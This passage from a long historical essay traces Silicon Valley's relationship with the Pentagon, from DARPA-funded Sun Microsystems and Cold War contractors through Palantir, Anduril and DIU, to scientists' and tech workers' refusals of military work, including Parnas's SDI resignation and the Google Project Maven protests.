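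Some of the valley's most admired computer companies also grew out of military research money. The main funder was the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which in 1977 began paying for university work on chip design and new kinds of computer. Andreas Bechtolsheim, a doctoral student, used a DARPA grant to design a powerful desktop computer for the Stanford University Network. In 1982 he and William Joy, who had improved the Unix operating system at Berkeley with DARPA funding, formed Sun Microsystems, named after the network's initials. DARPA then helped universities buy Sun workstations, when academic institutions bought as much as 80 percent of the company's output. Most accounts of Sun's success focus on its decision to share its technical designs with competitors, but Heinrich argues that they should also include the Pentagon's role.

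The Pentagon also found new suppliers for the custom parts it could not get from the big chip makers. By the end of the Cold War, LSI Logic, a start-up founded in 1981, was getting $80 million a year from military business, more than a fifth of its revenue. Performance Semiconductor, a Sunnyvale firm with 425 employees, depended on the military for 60 percent of its revenue.

### Why defense firms failed in civilian markets

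When military orders began to shrink in the late 1980s, Lockheed, Ford Aerospace and their neighbors tried to sell to civilians, as Fairchild had done. Most failed, partly because of habits that had served them well with the Pentagon. Their military customers cared most about performance and often let them renegotiate a price years after signing, and engineers who worked this way lost track of costs. In 1975, Lockheed bid to build communications satellites for an international consortium, and its proposal scored lowest of all the bids on both money and technology.

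Their factories were also the wrong size. Ford Aerospace won a civilian satellite contract in 1976, but its Palo Alto plant was too small to finish the seven satellites on time. When Ford sold the business at the end of the Cold War, the business still got more than 70 percent of its revenue from the military and NASA. The buyer, Loral, rebuilt much of the plant to build twelve satellites a year instead of two, and brought in European partners, which military contracting rules had discouraged. Its revenue rose from $355 million in 1990 to $1.4 billion in 1996. Loral then sold its defense business to Lockheed for $9.1 billion. Its success suggests that a defense firm could move into civilian work if it was willing to change how it operated.

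The government also would not let Lockheed sell its best technology. Lockheed's spy satellites reputedly took pictures with ten times the resolution of any commercial system, and map makers and city planners would have paid for them, but the Pentagon and the Commerce Department refused the company a license. They also blocked a plan to turn retired nuclear missiles into launchers for commercial satellites. About half of Lockheed's missile and space revenue came from programs so secret that the government did not officially admit they existed, so the company could not easily show that work to commercial customers.

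Lockheed's largest civilian order, to build satellites for a global mobile-phone network called Iridium, also ended badly. Sixteen of the satellites failed in orbit, few people bought the service, and Iridium, which was led by Motorola, went bankrupt. A company that supplied phone service to the Pentagon bought the network, and the Pentagon became its largest user.

### The end of the Cold War

In the fall of 1993 William Perry, the deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen executives of defense contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. In 1964 he had founded a contractor himself, ESL, a Sunnyvale company that made electronics and software for military reconnaissance. He told his guests that the coming defense cuts would not be "a little dip" but "a new low plateau". Executives later called the evening the Last Supper. Over the next two decades mergers reduced more than 75 defense firms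 to five big ones, and Lockheed combined with Martin Marietta to form the largest.

Silicon Valley's smaller contractors had fewer choices. Performance Semiconductor went out of business in the early 1990s. Watkins-Johnson, which made parts for air-to-air missiles, tried selling chip-making equipment but did not know how to market it. In 1997 it gave up defense work to become a wireless company. Perry's old firm, ESL, turned from battlefield electronics to traffic-monitoring systems, then lost a $150 million highway project to a group led by General Motors.

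Chip makers had moved away from the Pentagon long before Perry's dinner. The military was already less than 6 percent of their market in 1973, twenty years earlier. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, nonetheless traces the "Great Schism" between the Pentagon and commercial technology to the dinner. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of the industry's return to defense work, begins with the same story. The 1990s did shrink the missile, satellite and military electronics firms, which had been the valley's main remaining link with the Pentagon. The internet companies starting up at the time could sell to consumers and had little need for government work.

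The Pentagon was also a difficult customer. On September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that its rules were so burdensome that many businesses had "simply chosen not to do business" with it. The next day's terrorist attacks changed his priorities. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Bulletin that much of the defense budget then went to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and to technology for them, such as armored vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

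### In-Q-Tel, Palantir and two lawsuits

The intelligence agencies made the first organized attempt to bring the two sides together. In 1999 the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital firm that invests in start-ups whose products could be useful to spies. Its best-known investment was about $2 million in Palantir, which Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others started in 2003 to make software that helps analysts search large amounts of government data. The sum was small, but it gave the new company backing from the customers it wanted, and by 2008 Palantir was doing business with national security agencies.

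Karp has said that a company devoted to government work was unusual at the time, and in a 2025 book he mocked a generation of founders who talked about lofty purposes and then built photo-sharing apps. He has a commercial interest in this account, but his description of the other founders is broadly right. In 2003 a start-up that wanted to work for spies and soldiers had to justify that choice to investors and recruits in a way that an online shop did not.

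Access to the Pentagon did not guarantee large contracts, and two newcomers sued. In April 2014 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sued the Air Force over an order for 36 rocket cores. The Air Force had ordered them from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without competitive bidding. The two sides settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to bidding. A few months later it certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket to carry military satellites.

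Palantir sued the Army in 2016. The Army wanted to pay a contractor to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system, and Palantir argued that it already had a product the Army could buy. A 1994 law, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it builds its own. Palantir won, and in 2019 the Army chose it for the work. Palantir executives still say that the act "may be the most violated law on the books". The case established that the Army had to consider buying software off the shelf, whereas SpaceX's had won the company the right to compete against an established supplier.

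### The Pentagon opens an office in Mountain View

In April 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter gave a speech at Stanford announcing a new Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to sign contracts with technology companies in months instead of years. The office opened in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google's headquarters. Two of its early leaders, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, later wrote that appeals to defend the Western order may not have moved the skeptics in Carter's audience, but "they did care about money".

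The office had to deal with companies that did not need its business. The Pentagon is the only buyer of aircraft carriers, and it was used to dictating terms. But in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer", said Lauren Dailey, who handled purchasing for the unit. Dailey found that an amendment in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 offered a way around the usual rules. It let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production if it had bought the prototype under an "other transaction agreement", the kind of flexible deal that OpenAI later signed.

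That helped with a problem contractors call the Valley of Death. A start-up could build a prototype the military liked and run out of money while it waited years for a production contract. The new office paired these agreements with a simple contest in which the Pentagon described a problem and companies pitched solutions in short papers, slides and videos. Because the government treated this as a competition, the winner did not have to compete again for the production contract.

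In about its first three years the unit awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million, an average of $3.4 million each, which are small sums for the Pentagon. But its method of buying through other transaction awards spread well beyond the unit. The whole department made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way of buying software.

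### Anduril, venture capital and four lieutenant colonels

Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, took Palantir's approach further. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded it in 2017 with several partners, including Trae Stephens, an investor at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Christian Brose, used to run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 2025 Anduril took over the Army's troubled headset program from Microsoft, and in 2026 it announced new missile contracts with the Pentagon. Anduril can also push for changes in military purchasing rules. It published a 7,000-word plan for reforming military purchasing, and a former employee, Michael Obadal, is now under secretary of the Army.

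Venture capital followed, with investors putting about $27 billion into defense technology in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, reports that private investment in the top 100 private defense firms grew from $230 million in 2016 to $86 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is larger than PitchBook's total for the entire sector, so it must count more than one year's venture deals. If the group traced the history of today's top firms, that also explains part of the steep rise, since many of them barely existed in 2016. PitchBook's figures are safer to rely on, and they still show investment growing by about 80 percent in a year.

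Some of this money and interest has reached companies that never planned to be defense contractors. Sion Power, which developed batteries for electric cars, announced in 2026 that it would turn to products for military drones.

In June 2025 General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, who was then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had previously worked there. They belong to a new unit, the Executive Innovation Corps, and advise the Army part-time on technology. About half a century earlier, Noyce had complained that the officers who judged his research did not understand it. The new officers do understand the technology, but some of them work for companies that sell to the Army.

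### How much money is involved now?

Palantir is the clearest case of a company that has grown with the Pentagon. Its defense revenue rose by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which would make it more than fifty times as large by the end. The center counted at least $1.4 billion in Defense Department payments to Palantir since 2008. In 2025 the company signed a single Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Rallies' *Palantir lifts 2025 outlook with $1.18B Q3 revenue, secures $10B Army deal* also lists a $448 million Navy deal for logistics. The Pentagon has made Palantir's battlefield software, which grew out of Project Maven, a permanent program with long-term funding.

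Palantir's latest results recall the 1960s, when government orders for chips grew but made up a shrinking share of the market. In the second quarter of 2026, Palantir's American government revenue rose 90 percent from a year earlier, while its American commercial revenue rose 149 percent (Fortune, 2026). Its total revenue rose 96 percent to $2.3 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026). Its American commercial revenue also exceeded its American government revenue for the first time (Dina, 2026). Palantir shows no sign of losing interest in the Pentagon, but depends on it less than it once did.

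The Bulletin added up the money that the Defense Department had earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI companies. Each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The total was more than $5.8 billion, with contract ceilings much higher. That is about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. The five largest traditional contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending.

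Lockheed's missile company in Sunnyvale alone had $5.1 billion in defense sales in 1990, at the end of the Cold War, or more than $12 billion in today's money. The nine AI companies together get less than half that amount, though the count leaves out most defense start-ups. The Pentagon has returned quickly, but it is not yet as important to the technology industry as it once was to the valley.

### Why the Pentagon came back

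The Pentagon and the tech industry had begun working together again before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although the war is a popular explanation for the change. The Pentagon's yearly commitments under other transaction agreements grew more than sixfold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2021, which ended five months before the invasion. They reached nearly $12 billion, not counting pandemic spending, and rose by only about half in the next three years. Not all of this money went to technology firms, but the Pentagon's new way of buying was well established by the time the war began. Cheap drones and commercial software have mattered a great deal in the war, which probably persuaded some engineers and investors to support defense work. It also gave defense companies a place to show that their products worked.

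Rivalry with China fits the timing better. Carter's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to use artificial intelligence and automation to offset Chinese and Russian military advances, and he and Carter had concluded that the technology the Pentagon needed now came from private companies. This explains why the Pentagon changed its terms, but it does not show that the companies acted out of the same fear. Many of the people who speak most urgently about China also stand to profit from the response. Sankar, whose essays warn of a coming world war, sells software to the Army. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, led a national commission that called for more spending on military AI, and critics objected that he was investing in AI start-ups at the same time.

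The companies' motives look more like those of the 1960s. Chip makers moved toward buyers who wanted large quantities and asked for little paperwork, and software firms became interested in the Pentagon once it offered faster contracts, let them keep their intellectual property and gave them a route from prototype to steady income. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, compares the current boom to the California Gold Rush, except that taxpayers supply the gold. Money may be the best single explanation for the larger companies and the venture firms that arrived after 2015. It does not explain everything, since Palantir's founders chose government work when consumer software looked like the easier way to get rich.

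Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 sped up this shift. He signed orders to simplify military purchasing, and Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk" so that troops would face less risk in the field. Several officials came from the industry or invested in it. The nine companies in the Bulletin's count had already raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing under President Barack Obama, told the Bulletin that other transaction agreements are useful in some cases but also an ideal vehicle for sweetheart deals.

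Fortune (2025) reported that Karp credits Palantir's growth partly to its close ties with the government. But the Pentagon opened its Silicon Valley office under Obama, and spending through the new agreements kept rising under Trump and then Biden. Palantir's commercial sales in the United States have also been growing faster than its government sales, which suggests that political favor is not the main reason for its success.

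## Who refused military work before Google's staff did?

Robert Noyce kept military research money out of Fairchild's laboratories, with rare exceptions, for commercial reasons. People who refused such money because they objected to a war or a weapon mostly worked elsewhere, and many were students or professors. The largest dispute in the valley was at Stanford, where the Navy had paid for much of the early electronics research.

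### Stanford, 1969

The trouble started in May 1966, when Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had spent eight years on a CIA-funded study of communications and surveillance, alongside secret contracts for the armed forces. Leslie (1993) recounts in *The Cold War and American Science* that fifty students and professors picketed the administration. Frederick Terman, who had built up the university's military research, answered that academic freedom also protected professors who wanted to do classified work. A faculty committee studied the matter for a year and left the rules much as they were.

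Students had meanwhile found a bigger target in the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit the university had set up in 1946 to do research for West Coast industry. SRI lost money until it sought military contracts. By 1965 the government supplied 82 percent of its revenue, including about 64 percent from military contracts. Some of the military work concerned chemical weapons and the suppression of insurgents in Thailand. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university itself.

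On April 3, 1969, several antiwar groups formed the April Third Movement. Its research guidelines, reproduced in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, called on Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute to end all classified research, chemical and biological weapons work, counterinsurgency research and applied military research. A review board would meet in public and could veto any contract that broke the rules.

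Six days later students took over the Applied Electronics Laboratory and stopped its researchers from working. Hundreds of people took part, according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, which participants compiled. They used the laboratory's print shop to publish their case and handed out flyers inviting Stanford's employees to come and talk. They debated whether to take the classified files and decided to leave them alone. The occupation ended after nine days, when the university's president threatened to suspend them.

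The students won their demand on classified research. On April 18, a rally of some 8,000 people voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the issue. The engineering dean announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts, and on April 24 the faculty senate passed rules that effectively ended classified research on campus. About $2 million in contracts at the electronics laboratories no longer qualified under the new rules.

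They lost on SRI in May, when the trustees voted to separate it from the university without restricting its research. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI building, and police drove them off with clubs and tear gas and arrested sixteen people. The trustees also took named students to court. SRI would pay for its independence with 1 percent of its yearly revenue until the payments reached $25 million, which would have taken 43 years at its 1969 revenue of $58 million.

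The movement had always opposed separating SRI from Stanford. It warned in its guidelines that an independent SRI would be freer to serve the military and would take on classified work, "quite possibly the same projects which Stanford University is now refusing". This happened within months, when one Stanford laboratory closed and 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI. Six others started their own business. Much of the work Stanford had stopped doing continued a couple of miles away.

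Most of the people whose research the occupiers were trying to stop did not welcome the effort, and many talked of leaving Stanford and taking their contracts with them. A poll of SRI employees found little sympathy for restrictions of any kind. When graduate students later compared accounts of about a hundred Pentagon contracts, they found that the professors mostly talked about fundamental questions, while the Pentagon's contract monitors mostly talked about military uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that whether research counted as basic depended on who was looking at it.

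### Computer workers against the Vietnam War

Programmers were organizing in New York at about the same time. In 1969 a group later named Computer People for Peace petitioned the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field. Logic's *Mainframe, Interrupted*, an interview with the organizer Joan Greenbaum, quotes the petition. It asked the society to oppose the war in Vietnam, the American military presence around the world, discrimination in computing and the building of mass data banks. New York members collected 320 signatures against the military's use of technology, according to Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers. They also raised bail for Clark Squire, a programmer arrested over his activity with the Black Panthers.

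The group started out as "Computer Professionals for Peace" and dropped "Professionals" in October 1970 because members thought the word sounded elitist. In her own account, Greenbaum, who had learned programming at IBM, writes that the group had little to do with students, since hardly any students yet thought of themselves as computer scientists. Its members were working programmers, the closest counterpart in this period to the tech workers who protested half a century later.

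They got the society's 1970 conference to include panels on the social effects of computing. There, an allied group from Stanford, Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, called for a "not-to-work" pledge against firms with military contracts. A programmer could keep such a pledge by turning down a job, without changing an employer's mind. The petition also went to a professional society, so people could sign it without confronting their employers. Few people remember the group today, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*.

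The next group of this kind, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), lasted more than thirty years. It grew out of an electronic discussion group that computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center began on Xerox's message system in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. The founders were probably motivated by fear of nuclear destruction, as the history *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* says. The notice that dissolved the organization, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, says instead that CPSR began in order to question a Pentagon program for using artificial intelligence in war, but the Pentagon did not announce that program until 1983.

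CPSR's early members read military planning documents and published technical criticism of them, explaining what computers could not be relied on to do in battle. Some of the money they questioned funded their own field. They tried to persuade the public and Congress, and members did not have to give up a job or a grant to take part. Their strongest material came from someone who had worked for the Pentagon for years.

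### David Parnas resigns

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research program for a system of sensors and weapons, many in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to run the battle, and in 1985 the program's managers appointed a panel to advise them on the computing.

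David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the panel, went to its first meeting, and resigned on June 28, 1985. He had advised the Navy since the early 1970s and wrote that he had never objected to defense research in general. In his letter of resignation, held in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985), he wrote that he believed the panel's work would be useless and that he could not "in good conscience" go on taking money for it. The pay was $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, which also reported that no other scientist hired by the program was known to have quit.

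He enclosed eight short essays, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They start from a difference between software and most other things engineers make. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tested it at ten tons and at twelve can trust it at eleven. A slight change in a program's input can put it in a completely different state, so a successful test of one case is little evidence that similar cases will work.

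Engineers can test every state of a simple switching device. Computer chips have far more states, but they consist mostly of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test separately. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition. If a program's behavior depends on *n* independent yes-or-no conditions, the number of cases is

2ⁿ

With 100 conditions, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases. A machine checking a billion cases every second since the Big Bang would have checked less than a thousandth of them.

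People rely on software anyway because programmers make it dependable by correcting the mistakes users find after its release. Parnas had seen the military do the same. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

A missile shield would not get that chance. Only a nuclear attack could test it under real conditions, and that would last about half an hour, too short a time for anyone to fix a bug. Other features made it even less likely to work the first time. Its programmers would have to build in assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the attack. The attack might knock out some of the computers and the links between them, and nobody could predict which. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance.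 The system would also be the largest software project ever attempted, and its parts would keep changing independently.

Parnas then considered alternatives to testing. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. But the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. The artificial intelligence of the time often copied human experts' rules, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Better programming methods reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before.

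He concluded that the software might work, but that nobody could know this before they needed it. Reagan's aim depended on knowing, because a country would be unlikely to give up its own missiles for a shield it could not trust.

The last essay was about money. Colleagues had told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the program to continue because it might pay for good research. In his letter he wrote that almost everyone he knew in the military industry saw "a new 'pot of gold'". He also thought most of the officials who handed out the Pentagon's research money were unqualified to judge the work, a complaint Noyce had made two decades before.

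### The panel's reply

The members who stayed included professors from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley, and a researcher from ESL, the Sunnyvale contractor that William Perry had founded. Their report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), came out that December and concluded that technology that could be developed "within the next several years" would make the necessary software possible.

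The panel agreed with Parnas that nobody could ever run a full-scale test. But it pointed out that people trusted the American nuclear missile force, which nobody could fully test either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of such missiles to hit, because one missile's failure does not make another fail. The panel wanted the parts of the shield to be similarly independent. The orbiting weapons would form small battle groups that acted largely on their own, without a central computer tracking everything. Engineers could test one group, simulate thousands of attacks, and work out from the results how the whole shield would perform. Tight coordination between the groups would have improved performance by only about 20 percent, so the panel was willing to give up most of that coordination.

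The report also criticizes the program. The contractors had treated the software as an accessory accounting for less than 5 percent of the cost, and none of the designs the panel saw dealt properly with testing. The panel expected the first shields to be far from perfect and mainly to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

This is a serious answer on the size and complexity of the software, but it is weaker on whether failures would be independent. Missiles mostly fail one at a time, but if every battle group ran the same program, a single mistake about Soviet decoys could disable all of them at once. Test flights also resemble a real missile launch far more closely than any exercise could resemble an enemy attack designed to surprise. Parnas's argument loses much of its force against a partial shield, which can be useful even if it often fails. The panel therefore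 answered him partly by setting a lower goal than Reagan had.

The two sides argued in public for months. Bowyer's *Video Review* summarizes a debate at MIT that CPSR's Boston chapter filmed. The panel members Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen defended the feasibility of the software against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In July 1985 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who was not on the panel, drafted a reply that accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence". The Stanford file archive SAILDART (1985) preserves the draft. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), in the New York Times, reported that Parnas told a congressional committee in December that the country could not trust such software.

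The letter also reached the White House in September 1985, when a member of the National Security Council staff attached it to a memo for Admiral John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser. Parnas lost his consulting fee but remained a professor. The program continued, but nobody built the shield Reagan had described, so neither side's prediction was really tested.

### Thousands of physicists refuse the money

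SDI's managers wanted more from universities than research. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that one manager, James Ionson, had said academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. Paul Gray, MIT's president, replied that his university "will not be so used". The recruiting drive that spring had brought in about 3,000 inquiries from scientists.

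Professors at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a boycott at about the same time. In their pledge, which the American Physical Society has posted, signers called the program "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued, in line with Ionson's remark, that a researcher who took part would lend a university's name to the program while it was seeking support in Congress.

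In October 1985, the Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed it at 12 of them. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

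Signing could cost a researcher funding. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), "That's where the money is these days," and that other funds were getting tight. Critics could also lose other military grants. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told the Senate that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

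Jack Ruina made a different objection in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but warned against pressing colleagues to refuse its money. Terman had made the same argument in 1966, but Ruina shared the protesters' doubts. Unlike the Stanford rules, the pledge bound only those who signed it, but a young physicist who wanted the money might not have felt very free to take it in a department where most of the faculty had signed.

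The pledge also went further than most physicists wanted. A survey firm working for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, telephoned 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. A physicist could think the shield was a bad idea and still see nothing wrong with a grant to study lasers.

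The boycott did not leave the program short of scientists. Simon Worden, an Air Force officer who worked for SDI's director, said that only a small share of technical people had signed and that very little of the program's research was basic research. He had an interest in playing the boycott down, but his second point is plausible, because contractors and weapons laboratories could do the engineering without university physicists. The signers could still withhold their approval, which had some value, since Ionson had been trying to get it. They also made the argument over the program much harder for Congress to overlook. Nobody can separate their influence from the effects of the program's costs, its technical problems and the end of the Cold War.

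### Why company scientists wrote a letter instead

A second protest, for people in corporate and government laboratories, began in March 1986. Its sponsors included Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist retired from Bell Labs, John Backus of IBM, who invented the programming language FORTRAN, and Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs, a co-author of the Unix operating system. *Open Letter to Congress* (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986) called a complete shield infeasible for the foreseeable future and asked Congress to cut the program back to exploratory research, but its signers did not pledge to refuse any work.

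Physics Today explained that laboratory staff usually had little control over where their money came from, and that for some of them a pledge might have been "tantamount to promising to resign". A professor can decline to apply for a grant and keep the job, but an engineer at a company works on what the company has agreed to deliver, so refusing a project means refusing an order. The sponsors of the letter were as eminent as anyone who signed the pledge and made much the same criticism, but a stronger promise would have put their colleagues' jobs at greater risk.

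The other cases fit this pattern. The Stanford students risked their places at the university, but they did not depend on the contracts for a living. Parnas was an outside adviser and could leave the panel without leaving his employer. Computer People for Peace had members in industry, and CPSR grew out of a corporate laboratory as well as a university, but both addressed professional societies, the public and Congress. Employees did not make their own company drop a military contract in any of these cases. Stanford did end its classified research under pressure from students and other faculty, but many of the people doing that research opposed the decision.

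The long tradition of refusing military work was therefore mostly in universities, where people could turn down a sponsor without defying an employer, and it is an overstatement to say that tech workers have always refused. Still, some people in the industry objected before Google's staff did in 2018. Programmers were organizing against the Vietnam War in 1969, and scientists at IBM and Bell Labs criticized SDI under their own names. Silence inside a company is also poor evidence of consent when people could lose their jobs for speaking up, and thousands of engineers at Lockheed and its neighbors may have had doubts that they never put in writing.

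## Why did Google give up Project Maven in 2018?

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, after thousands of them had signed a letter against it. Employees who protested over Vietnam or missile defense had won nothing comparable from their companies. The order of events is fairly clear, but it is harder to establish why Google made the decision.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Google

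The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reports that the first goal was software that could find up to 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles, and let the military track people as they came and went from different places. The software examined the video one frame at a time and marked whatever it recognized. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the program, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, about an early trial in Somalia. The software would recognize an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

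Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran Maven day to day and wanted Google more than any other company. By Manson's account, he first tried DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, but got no reply. He also tried Google Brain, its other main AI research group, without success. He ended up with Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, which was looking for customers. Cukor hoped it would supply software to recognize objects in drone video and a digital map, similar to Google Earth, to display them for military use.

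Google Cloud won the Project Maven work in September 2017. In an email to colleagues that month, Aileen Black of its defense sales team described a five-month "race among AI heavyweights". Black valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. The email appears in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

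When the contract became public in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said the company was supplying open-source programming tools for recognizing objects in unclassified data, and that the software would flag images for a person to review, "for non-offensive uses only". An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained describes closer involvement. In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone crews, to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering harder tasks than detecting and classifying objects.

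*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and things. This is evidence of the Pentagon's aims, but it doesn't show what Google's managers knew.

### From an internal post to 4,000 signatures

Some employees objected almost as soon as Google signed the contract. Ben Tarnoff, a co-founder of Logic magazine, interviewed one of the campaign's organizers, who used the name Kim. According to Kim, people in the cloud division, Google Brain, DeepMind and other teams took their concerns to human resources, to the ethics compliance staff and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. When that failed, they described the project on Google's internal social network. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones also drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account posted by the AI Now Institute.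 Word spread through the company in late February 2018, and Gizmodo broke the story on March 6. Kim was not a neutral source, but journalists' reports mostly agree with Kim's account.

The objectors then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kim recalls that the letter got about a hundred signatures on its first night and a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting that day, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice staff had besides the question period. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered something like "Letting you ask that question is the voice that you have." Many employees found this tone-deaf, and hundreds more signed. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by the time the New York Times wrote about it in early April, according to a summary posted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Business & Human Rights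 Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reports that dozens of senior engineers signed.

The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Its signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven immediately and to enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, demands reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018). They also argued that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

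Small groups across the company then started their own projects. One kept a list of people who had resigned, another submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting, and a third posted daily jokes about it on an internal meme site. Kim says the company's leaders began using the memes to measure how much staff were talking about the contract. The leaders also held three two-hour meetings open to any employee, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. They said that ethics was complicated and that they were drafting principles, but could not pause the business in the meantime.

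Outsiders joined the protest. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, started a petition calling on Google to drop Maven and on Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published a letter from academics that eventually had more than 700 signers, including Terry Winograd, the former doctoral adviser of Google co-founder Larry Page. Kim thought this letter put great pressure on Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud and a Stanford professor.

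About a dozen people had resigned by mid-May, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some objected to AI in drone warfare or to any military work, while others complained that executives had become less open about decisions and less willing to listen. One said, "I realised I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google." Nearly 4,000 people had signed the letter by then. Tarnoff gives nearly 5,000 signatures and dozens of resignations, which may include people who acted later.

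### "No follow-on to Maven"

The Intercept published the sales team's emails on Thursday, May 31. Greene had told a staff meeting that the contract was for "only" $9 million, but Black's email put Google's share at $15 million and predicted much more: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole program. In that case, Google could have hoped for $125 million to $150 million a year, based on its 50 to 60 percent share of the first deal. Black also called Maven "directly related" to JEDI, the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar cloud contract, and wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". Employees who had heard that Maven was a small, one-off project now had reason to doubt it.

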